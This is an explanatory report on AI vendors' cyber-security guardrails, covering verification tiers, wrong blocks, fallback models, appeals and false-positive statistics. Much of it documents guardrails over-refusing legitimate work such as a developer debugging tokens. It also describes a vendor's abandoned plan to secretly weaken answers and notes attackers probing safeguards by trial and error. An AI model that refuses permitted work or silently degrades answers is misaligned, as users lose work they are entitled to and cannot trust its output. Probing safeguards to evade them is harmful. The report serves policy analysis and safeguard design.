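| Harmful requests blocked | 676 | about 7 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | about 20,000 |
| Losses prevented | $3,380,000 | $33,800 |
| Cost of wrong blocks | $99,900 | about $100,000 |

The probe prevents about 34 times as much harm as it causes among unvetted users, but among vetted users it causes about three times as much harm as it prevents. The vendor should therefore turn it off for vetted users, even though it is equally accurate for both groups.

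If a missed attack cost $50,000, the probe would be worth keeping for vetted users too, but the vendor should still set a lower threshold for unvetted users. Using the lower threshold for vetted users would catch about one more attack, saving $55,500 on average, but would add $186,500 in wrong blocks. For unvetted users, it would catch 111 more attacks and add the same cost in wrong blocks.

A single stolen account can erase the benefit of vetting. Suppose a vetted group has 1,000 accounts that send 1,000 requests each. If an attacker steals one account and uses it only for attacks, the group's base rate rises to about one in 1,000, the same as if nobody had been vetted. Vendors therefore have good reason to require secure logins and to keep monitoring approved users.

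Vetting can also make things worse for users who don't go through it. Before the vendor separated vetted users from the rest, about one request in 2,000 was harmful. After the separation, the rate among unvetted users was one in 1,000. The vendor then had more reason to block them, even though their behavior hadn't changed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level in spring and summer 2026. Security professionals could apply for free to have Anthropic lift blocks on high-risk dual-use work in Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to an applicant on 2 September, limits the approval to one organization and to the uses described in the application. The approval unblocks basic penetration testing and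 bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward), but not ransomware development. Some organizations that secure critical software could get access to Claude Mythos separately, through Project Glasswing.

On 6 October, Anthropic combined both routes into three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Everyone else has the generally available models, whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to the announcement. In early December, the tiers were as follows.

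| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | organizations and individuals | organizations | organizations |
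| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Main evidence | identity or business check, description of the work | also proof of testing work, such as an accreditation or certified staff | also authority to test such systems; review together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer | none |

The change helped analysts more than testers. A malware analyst can now use Mythos, which the single-level program didn't offer. Penetration testing now requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. To qualify, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent work sample or client reference. Existing members can keep the old terms for the models they already had.

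When the tiers opened in October, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within seven business days, more than three times its earlier target. It has since cut the target to two days for Defense Access. Applicants who request a higher tier but so far qualify only for a lower one get the lower one while the review continues.

All tiers require multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity besides the password. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant kind, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake website. Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, which customers' programs use to identify themselves. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains the replacement, in which a program proves its identity through a system the customer already uses and receives a short-lived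 credential. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

Anthropic retains members' data to look for misuse. Organizations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program for internal work without retention. The retention requirement also restricts the program on some cloud services. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use Claude, doesn't support human review of automated safety flags, so the program is open there only to organizations with an exemption. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing for every model and location they use.

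Membership covers only an organization's own code, products and systems. A firm that investigates incidents for clients needs separate approval for each service, which takes about a week. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. A member that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

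Approval often has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a role or workspace. An API organization that exceeds its user limit for either of the two higher tiers loses the access the program grants in every workspace until it removes someone. Membership doesn't loosen Anthropic's guardrails in other fields, such as biology.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI said it didn't want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it could automate.

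OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how three levels of access treated related requests in May. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refused or the chat was flagged. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but it wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialized testing, wrote a program for attacking live targets and tried it on a local test server.

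In August, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives users the general models with looser guardrails, and Red adds models trained for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced offensive requests with standard guardrails and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

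Blue removed the separate filters, but the model's trained refusals still applied to these requests. Verification therefore helps only if the vendor loosens the guardrail that is blocking the user. Since the test covers tasks such as building exploit chains, the small gain from Blue is weak evidence of how much it helps with malware analysis or incident response, the work it is meant for.

OpenAI has since made the difference between the tiers matter more. By the end of November, the rules were:

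| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking vulnerabilities and patches | advanced authorized security testing, controlled vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | organizations; individuals aged 18 or over | organizations |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | standard guardrails | fewer refusals |
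| Target for a decision | none stated | none stated |

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals. Because Red is now closed to individual applicants, a researcher working alone can't get looser guardrails on OpenAI's newest models, however well she proves her identity. She can get looser guardrails on GPT-6 Sol, so she has to choose between a newer model and fewer refusals.

Individuals need a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and a physical security key. Daybreak doesn't change an organization's data retention settings, but OpenAI requires an extra safety setup before an organization that has opted out of retention can use GPT-6 Cyber. Both tiers cover only internal work, and a separate partner program covers services to customers. Daybreak also works on Amazon Bedrock, but with the older GPT-5.6 models. Daybreak's looser guardrails are off by default, and in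 the Codex app an approved user must switch them on before making a request.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched an equivalent program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, giving priority to governments, critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Members get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which they can use in CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities.

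According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their background. Members may analyze malware and reverse engineer software for defense or academic research. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and they must track its use and require phishing-resistant logins. Individuals cannot apply to the program.

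### Three people and the rules

An incident responder at a large bank does the work these programs were designed for. Anthropic's Defense Access covers her investigations and malware samples, and Daybreak Blue covers the same work on some OpenAI models. The bank probably also qualifies for Fairwind. But she can't apply on her own. The bank's administrator has to apply and then give her access.

The bank needs to finish all of that before an attack, because even a two-day review is too slow for an investigation that AI could finish in hours, as it did at Hugging Face. It should also test the approved account on an old incident, so that it doesn't find out during the next one that a role is unassigned or a switch is off. If the bank uses Claude only through Bedrock and has no retention exemption, it needs another way to reach the model.

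An independent malware researcher has fewer options. He can apply for Defense Access if he has a paid plan and a passport, and for Daybreak Blue if he also has a security key. If a company hires him to analyze a sample, Anthropic treats that as work for a customer, which needs separate approval. To turn the sample into a working tool that imitates the original attacker, he needs Red Team Access, which requires an organization.

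A web developer who encounters encoded data only in access tokens and server logs might ask why users keep getting logged out, paste in an expired token and receive a cyber refusal. Anthropic states that everyday secure development doesn't require verification, so the block is an error under its own policy. She still has no answer, though, and may never think of the remedy available to the researcher. In its block message in May, OpenAI invited users to join its program "to get authorized for security work", but she wouldn't describe fixing a login page as security work.

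Even if she knew about the program, she might be right not to apply. If a guardrail wrongly blocks her once every 20 working days and each block costs her $5, she loses about $60 a year. An hour spent applying would cost her about the same, and she would also have to hand over a passport and accept data retention. But a million developers like her would together lose about $60 million a year. A remedy that each user has to request will miss these losses, because each person's loss is too small to act on.

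Her employer could solve the problem by applying for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for developers who do "security or security-adjacent work". On Anthropic's Team plans, an approval applies to every user. But someone at the company would first have to notice the blocks and recognize them as a guardrail problem.

If a prompt-injection detector stops her agent instead, verification won't help. Anthropic's program loosens only Anthropic's own cyber guardrails, so a detector that her company bought from another vendor will still flag the same JSON record.

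### Delay, identity documents and privacy

In November, Claude Code refused to finish a one-line security fix for the developer who writes as techtipsy. The developer had read the program's requirements and rejected them. They objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and submitting a passport to protect their own service, with no guarantee of approval.

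Anthropic's two-day target partly addresses the complaint about delay, and some people wait less. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, a system administrator, describes being blocked in Claude Code in September, under the single-level program, and having access unlocked the same day. Red Team applicants wait longer, which Anthropic attributes to high demand.

The passport requirement also raises a concern about biometric data. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the check generates a template of the user's face from a selfie and compares it with the document. Anthropic uses Persona, a company that also processes identity documents for OpenAI's program, according to Willison (2026). Discord chose Persona for age checks in February and reversed the decision after users objected.

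Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Both companies may use them only for verification, fraud prevention and legal obligations, according to the same page. These promises address deliberate misuse, but they can't rule out a theft from Persona, and a person whose selfie is stolen can't change their face as they would a password.

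Data retention may be a bigger obstacle for companies than passport checks. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters. An incident log can contain customers' personal data and working credentials, which the company may have promised not to share. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let eligible organizations store retained data in cloud systems they control. This would help large companies, but independent researchers will probably still have to choose between privacy and fewer blocks.

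There is still a sound argument for monitoring, because a passport shows who opened an account but not who is using it today or whether that person has started attacking others. Without usage records, a vendor would find it much harder to spot the one stolen account in a thousand that cancels the benefit of vetting. A fair compromise would be to keep flagged exchanges for a limited time and delete the rest.

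### Exclusion by country or employer

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In a forum thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia reports that verification failed about ten times with an ID card and a passport. OpenAI lists the country as supported for ordinary use of its models, so the applicant couldn't tell whether a regional limit or a technical fault caused the failures.

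In October, Anthropic listed its grounds for exclusion: a country's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the model to other uses, and the risk that a government forces a member to share access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a vendor that vets a company's staff learns little about what the company's government may demand later. But the rule may also exclude a laboratory that analyzes ransomware for the police, even though the laboratory's work is as defensive as a bank's security work.

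Governments can override a vendor's judgment about who gets access. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that the US government had effectively barred everyone except US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned in July, but the government still helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, including some outside the US.

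### When verification itself is wrong

Verification can also reject legitimate users. In one OpenAI forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes getting into Anthropic's program immediately and then failing OpenAI's check four or five times, even though Persona accepted the researcher's documents each time. A teammate got in after a few attempts on different devices. OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result and that the program allowed no retries or appeals.

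In August, some users who already had Daybreak Blue lost it. One of them reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical fault and advised reapplying, but the new check returned "ineligible". OpenAI acknowledged the error and apologized, but didn't promise to restore anyone's access. The fault may have let in some people who should have failed, which would explain the new checks, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

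OpenAI has since relaxed its rule on retries, so users can try again when the system offers them the option. Support staff still can't explain or change a result. OpenAI may have a good reason for withholding explanations, because they would also help someone with a forged passport. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and said in the summer that it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake.

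Wrongly rejecting a legitimate applicant does more harm than wrongly blocking a single request, because the applicant remains exposed to all the blocks that follow. A false positive rate per request also doesn't count these rejections. Neither company appears to publish the share of legitimate applicants it rejects, or how often its guardrails still block the people it approves.

### Limits by organization, product or customer

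Vendors can vet an employer once, rather than each employee, and loosen the guardrails for its staff. Cursor's documentation describes a setting that lets an approved company turn off Claude's cyber safeguards for chosen groups of employees (copy in Tech Dev Notes, 2026). This could cover the web developer without any effort on her part. But a company of 10,000 people has 10,000 accounts that attackers could steal, so its security team should probably get looser limits than its developers, who mostly need guardrails that don't wrongly flag tokens and logs.

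A vendor can also restrict what a product returns. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's own code and returns findings and suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Google similarly lets any Cloud customer use CodeMender with its public models.

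The same approach would suit the night-shift analyst. A log viewer that decodes `d2hvYW1p` and adds one sentence about `whoami` would help an attacker very little, so there is no need to verify her identity. The approach would suit the incident responder less well, because each question in an investigation depends on the previous answer, and no product designer can predict every question.

Customers can also set their own limits. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that getting into a vendor's program doesn't make a business ready to use such a model, and that the business needs its own guardrails. A company knows who works on its security team, which servers it owns and whether an incident is under way, while a vendor has to guess. The company could use this information to restrict an approved agent to its own servers, or to loosen its own misuse filter for the team on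 duty.

An operator shouldn't loosen a prompt-injection detector just because a user has been verified. The attacker is an outsider who planted instructions in a log or a web page, and vetting the analyst doesn't make her logs safer. She probably reads more text written by attackers than anyone else in the company. For this guardrail, it makes more sense to sort the data by who could have written it than to sort the users.

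## Notices, fallback models and appeals after a block

Many wrong blocks still happen despite verification programs, because approved users can still be wrongly blocked and most users never apply. The harm from a block depends on what happens after it. Suppose the night-shift analyst's company built her assistant on Claude Fable 5, and a misuse classifier blocks her question about `d2hvYW1p`.

### The first notice

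The company's software receives a refusal with a short explanation, such as Anthropic's example, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The explanation doesn't identify the log line that triggered the refusal. AWS's message for the same model cites Anthropic's Usage Policy, so an analyst might think she had broken a rule when she hadn't.

What a blocked user sees depends on the developer. Anthropic's own apps automatically send the request to a recent Opus model and show a notice naming that model, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. Through the API, the request ends unless the developer has set up a fallback. The refused response has no content, so a careless developer may show the user a blank reply.

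The developer may not notice a refusal either, because it counts as a successful response and error monitoring doesn't record it. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each fallback answer separately and to track the difference between the two counts. It charges for a cyber refusal that interrupts an answer, but not for one that arrives before any output.

OpenAI's notices cover a wider range of consequences.

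| Notice from OpenAI | What has happened | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| "This request requires additional safety checks" | A slower check is running | With an answer, or with "This content can't be shown" |
| The same notice on every request | Recent activity has triggered checks on the whole account | After a temporary period, which new flags can extend |
| `cyber_policy` error | OpenAI has blocked a request or revoked access to a model | For revoked access, after seven days or earlier through support |
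| `identifier blocked` error | OpenAI has cut off one user's identifier | OpenAI cannot currently lift it |

According to OpenAI, organizations that have opted out of data retention can get the `cyber_policy` error either for a single suspicious request or because their access has been revoked. If an unrelated request succeeds, the account still has access.

### When another model answers

Fallback almost fully solves the analyst's problem, because Claude Opus 4.8 can surely decode eight characters and she loses only a few seconds. It helps less with difficult work. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept triggering the fallback.

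One false positive can also affect later answers. After a fallback, the API sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which spares the user repeated refusals. But if the analyst's next question is about a spreadsheet, the weaker model will answer that too. These responses carry no fallback marker, because no model declined them, so Anthropic tells developers to check the model name in each response.

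Developers who run agents need to plan for refusals that automatic fallback doesn't catch, or an overnight job may leave some logs unread. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls that an agent's tools make, so a helper agent can still stop with a refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands. Anthropic also doesn't offer automatic fallback for batches, in which a company submits many requests at once and collects the answers later.

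While OpenAI runs an additional check on a GPT-5.6 request, the user may see a button that retries the request with Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI promised in June that this control would never switch models without telling the user. Codex users who suspect other rerouting can use a command in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) to check which model is answering.

When the classifier wrongly blocks a request but the fallback model answers it adequately, the user has no reason to complain, so no one reports the mistake to the vendor.

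### When the session stays blocked

A chat program normally sends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. If the classifier flags a log that an analyst pasted in an hour ago, it may flag the conversation again when she types "thanks". Cursor confirmed in its reply in *Request blocked by Anthropic* that the filter on Opus 4.7 checked the whole chat and the user's code.

The user-run page *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026) collects such cases. In one, a system administrator's agent printed a 17,000-line blocklist. In others, even a message saying only "ok" failed after the first block. Like Vaughan, the page attributes the blocks to security vocabulary that accumulates over a session. Outsiders can't check this explanation without the classifier's scores.

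Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends that developers reset the conversation automatically after a refusal. This lets the user resume work but discards all the task context built up in the conversation. An agent loses much less of that context if it regularly saves its findings to a file.

Automatically resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and each attempt counts against the customer's rate limit. If the vendor also counts flagged requests per account, an agent that retries a harmless request twenty times could make its owner look like a persistent attacker.

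### From a flag to a suspension

OpenAI says it classifies GPT-5 requests by risk. When an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to GPT-5. Anthropic also bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for the entire account, so one team's malware research could trigger a warning for colleagues who never work with malware.

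Safety identifiers let OpenAI revoke one user's access without cutting off a developer's other users. The developer attaches a stable code for each user to every request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. If a user's requests look suspicious, OpenAI can revoke that person's access after warnings and a human review. OpenAI also describes a separate identifier block that can't be lifted, currently for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a security analyst is more likely to face a temporary block.

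### Why Anthropic gave up hidden safeguards

Users can take these steps only if they know a guardrail has acted. Fable 5 originally didn't tell users when it restricted help with building advanced AI models, but Anthropic made the restriction visible after protests in June. The original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behavior), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

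*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic reversed the decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by trying variations until one succeeds, so the vendor has to spend time making it robust. A hidden safeguard doesn't give them that feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

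The original argument has some merit. If attackers couldn't find the boundary, a narrower safety margin might be enough, and fewer harmless requests would trigger the guardrail.

A false positive costs the user more when the safeguard is hidden. A user who sees a block can switch models, appeal or do the work by hand, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or spend an afternoon looking for a mistake they didn't make. If a visible block costs $5 and an unnoticed bad answer costs $60, the hidden safeguard must produce fewer than one-twelfth as many false positives to cost users less overall. Users can't report errors they don't notice, so outsiders can't check the vendor's claim that these errors are rare.

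Critics were mainly concerned about trust. They felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse (Fortune, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a further worry that the secrecy would hinder academic research. Once a vendor admits to secretly weakening some answers, every user who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the safeguard caused it, including the great majority it never affected.

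Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users get a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the restriction by saying that its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models and that it doesn't want foreign adversaries to erode the US lead in chips and the software that runs them.

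Later evidence suggests that a company can tell users about blocks and still have few false positives. By September, Anthropic was charging for early refusals in three categories, including this one, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives", though a low volume may partly reflect low traffic, and Anthropic gives no rate. Still, charging for refusals makes probing more expensive without hiding anything from honest users. Cyber refusals remain free, which suggests that false positives are more common in that category.

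### How much to explain

A vendor that notifies users of a block still has to decide how much detail to include. If it names the phrase that triggered a classifier or shows the score, an attacker can change the request and watch the score fall. That is a good reason to withhold both, at least in an automatic reply.

The case for withholding everything else is weaker. Attackers learn little from being told the policy area. They learn more from being told which message caused the block, but those with many accounts can find that out by trial and error. Honest users with one account risk suspension if they experiment, so withholding this information may hurt them more. A vendor could also save the fuller explanation for cases that a person has reviewed, since an answer that arrives a day later is of little use for automated probing.

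A company can be more open with its own staff about what a prompt-injection detector flags, because the analyst didn't write the suspicious text and needs to know which line the detector removed.

### Where a user can appeal

Anthropic has a form for disputing a specific block, but offers it to people already in its verification program. In its September approval email, Anthropic asks members to check first that they are using the approved organization and that the work isn't prohibited. If so, they can submit the details through the false positive escalation form, and staff will review the block.

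People outside the program whose legitimate work is being blocked can apply for looser guardrails through a different form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. The analyst would be requesting permission for log analysis, which Anthropic already allows everyone to do. Users of other companies' products have had even less guidance. In *Cyber blocks*, a Cursor user reports that Anthropic referred the request back to Cursor, which replied that it was still working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic has since opened the program to users of such platforms.

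Suspensions have a separate appeals process. Banned users log in to their account and fill out an appeal form, and members of an organization on hold can click "Request a review". People who dispute a warning have to send an email. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal.

A thumbs-down helps OpenAI improve its systems but doesn't remove checks from the account. For repeated blocks on harmless work, OpenAI tells users to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a redacted description of the task, and not to send passwords or proprietary data. This is sensible advice, but a reviewer may be unable to judge an encoded string without seeing it, and the request ID helps only if OpenAI kept the request.

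Users who appealed warnings and suspensions say they received little information. The developer who started *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* received a "cyber abuse" warning about a day after using Codex to build a tool that exports account records from the developer's own platform. The developer lost the appeal without learning which prompt had caused the warning or which part of the policy applied, and support treated the first decision as final. OpenAI's staff promised to pass on the suggestion for clearer warnings but had no timeline.

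Two other users had lost their accounts. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a team that had been scanning its own app for vulnerabilities asks for a second review after a final rejection. OpenAI had deactivated its account on 21 June. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user attributes the deactivation to commands for a server migration and learns that the forum generally doesn't handle account problems.

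Readers can't tell from these posts whether OpenAI was wrong, since a vulnerability scan looks much the same whoever owns the target. The complaint about missing explanations is better supported, because OpenAI told horiyuko157 that details of a detection "may not always be available" (*My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*).

A company that runs its own guardrails can correct false positives much faster. An operator who logs matches before turning on blocking can mark the wrong ones, exempt a trusted source and add the example to the test set the same day. If the company bought its detector from a vendor, it should check whether marking a false positive changes future decisions or only sends feedback.

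### What the published appeal figures cover

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish how many blocked requests users contest, how long reviews take or how many blocks the companies reverse. Anthropic does publish figures for banned accounts in the July edition of its 2026 transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), in the January edition of that page, and in *Platform Security* (2025).

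| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The ban figures cover every cause, including accounts opened from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about security work. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that its reviewers became more willing to reverse a decision.

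The figures also give a range for the number of wrong bans that is too wide to be of much use. If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

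### What appeals do to the cost

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 10,000 requests, users appeal 3% of those blocks, and reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed ones after two days:

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.80 = 240

The appeals process reverses 240 of the 10,000 mistaken blocks. Users never appealed 9,700 of the remaining 9,760, and reviewers wrongly upheld the other 60. Even a perfect, instant process would have reversed only the 300 that users appealed. Cutting the false positive rate by 3% of its value, say from 1% to 0.97%, would prevent the same number of mistaken blocks.

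A late reversal also recovers little. At $5 each, the 10,000 blocks cost users $50,000. By the time their blocks are reversed two days later, most of the 240 users who win their appeals have finished the work some other way or given up. If each appeal takes ten minutes of the user's time and ten of a reviewer's, each valued at $60 an hour, the 300 appeals add $6,000 to the cost.

Each reversal costs $25 and each wrong block costs users $5, so the appeals process saves money only if each reversal prevents more than five later blocks. Unblocking one request for one user rarely does that. But if reviewers notice that many of the 240 cases involve Kubernetes tokens, and that these tokens cause a fifth of all wrong blocks, one fix would prevent 2,000 of the next 10,000 wrong blocks and save users $10,000.

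Appeals help suspended users far more. If a wrongly suspended engineer loses an hour's work a day, at $60 an hour, a suspension covering five working days loses $300, and reversing it after two days saves $180. For a permanent ban, the saving grows with every day the user would have gone without access. A vendor with few reviewers should therefore review appeals against suspensions first, along with appeals against blocks during a live incident.

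### Estimating errors from unappealed blocks

The number of successful appeals is only a minimum for the number of wrong blocks, and it misrepresents which users they affect. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1,000 requests from security researchers, who appeal 200 times, and 9,000 from web developers, who appeal 100 times. Researchers would file two-thirds of the appeals but receive only a tenth of the wrong blocks. They know what a classifier is and where to find the appeal form, while a developer may just assume that the assistant is malfunctioning. A vendor that set its priorities by appeals would work mostly on the researchers' problems.

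Reviewing a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed corrects both distortions. Suppose the guardrail blocked 100,000 requests in all, including the 10,000 wrong ones, and received 500 appeals. Reviewers reversed 240 of them. They then draw 1,000 of the 99,500 unappealed blocks at random and find that 97 were wrong. With *R* reversals, *U* unappealed blocks and *w* errors in a sample of *n*,

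estimated wrong blocks = *R* + *U* × *w*/*n* = 240 + 99,500 × 97/1,000 ≈ 9,900

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,100 to 11,700. The appeals alone had revealed 240.

At ten minutes per block, the review takes about 167 hours. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours and widen the margin to about 3,300 either way, which is still far better than relying on appeals alone. To compare groups, the vendor should draw a separate sample from each.

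The estimate depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they overlook a fifth of the wrong blocks, they will find about 78 in the sample and estimate a total of 8,000. As in a detector test, they should work without seeing the score, and a second person should recheck some of the blocks they upheld, including the 260 rejected appeals. The vendor needs the blocked content for this review, so the sample will exclude customers who have opted out of data retention. Those customers could review a sample themselves and report only the totals.

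### A checklist for appeals

- Tell the user that a guardrail acted, which policy area it concerns and which model answered.
- Give every block an ID, and keep the flagged content long enough for someone to review it.
- Put the appeal link in the notice itself, and open it to users who haven't joined a verification program.
- Let the user appeal by ID, so that she doesn't have to paste logs or tokens into a form.
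- Give reviewers tools to decode common formats, and enough security training to tell an analysis of malware from an attempt to write it.
- Publish a target response time, with a faster queue for suspensions and live incidents.
- When a reviewer reverses a block, remove the flag from the user's record and return the conversation to the original model.
- State the outcome and the policy that applied, and say whether the block was an error or intended.
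- Have a different person handle a second review before a suspension becomes permanent.
- Review a random sample of unappealed blocks every month, with separate samples for groups such as security teams.
- Add confirmed errors to the guardrail's test set, and check that the next version no longer makes them.
- Publish the number of blocks, appeals and reversals, and the median time to a decision.

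## Reading vendors' false positive figures

In the summer of 2026, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of users' sessions, on about 8% of the tasks in one benchmark collection, on 42% of the model calls in another, and on nearly every biology and cybersecurity question that one testing company tried. All four figures can be true because they measure different things in different populations. An analyst can't use any of them to work out how often Fable 5 will block her harmless logs.

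### The published figures

Anthropic publishes more false positive figures than its competitors, but they are scattered across several sources. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the launch figure for Fable 5. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) each report a separate 85% reduction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports a 60% reduction for Fable 5.1. The system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 add test results. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding.

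| Figure | Counted per | Population | Published in 2026 | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: under 5% | session | early users | 9 June | any fallback, right or wrong |
| Opus 5: about 85% fewer cyber interventions than Fable 5 | not stated | Anthropic's tests | 24 July | any intervention |
| Fable 5: 42%; Opus 5: 5% | model call | 74 hard technical tasks | 24 July | any flag |
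| Fable 5: about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | not stated | Anthropic's tests across its products | 7 August | any biology-related fallback |
| Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer cyber interventions | session | "some users" | 1 September | any intervention |
| Fable 5.1: 0% on the API, 0.34% on claude.ai | prompt | harmless prompts on sensitive topics | 1 September | refusals by the model itself |
| Self-assessment: 1% | conversation | Fable 5 conversations | 16 October | false positives, apparently judged by a stronger classifier |

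Only the last row is explicitly called a false positive rate (FPR). Anthropic calls the figures in the row above over-refusal rates. Neither row covers the classifiers that block cybersecurity requests.

Anthropic's earlier figures were easier to interpret because each had a stated size, unit and population. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that classifiers for weapons requests raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The later version that Cunningham and colleagues tested in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of live queries. Neither figure separates correct refusals or flags from mistaken ones.

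The gap between 0.05% of queries and 5% of sessions is smaller than it looks. If each session had 20 queries, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect at most 1% of sessions. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Fable 5's broader classifiers, which also cover cybersecurity and, at launch, nearly all of biology.

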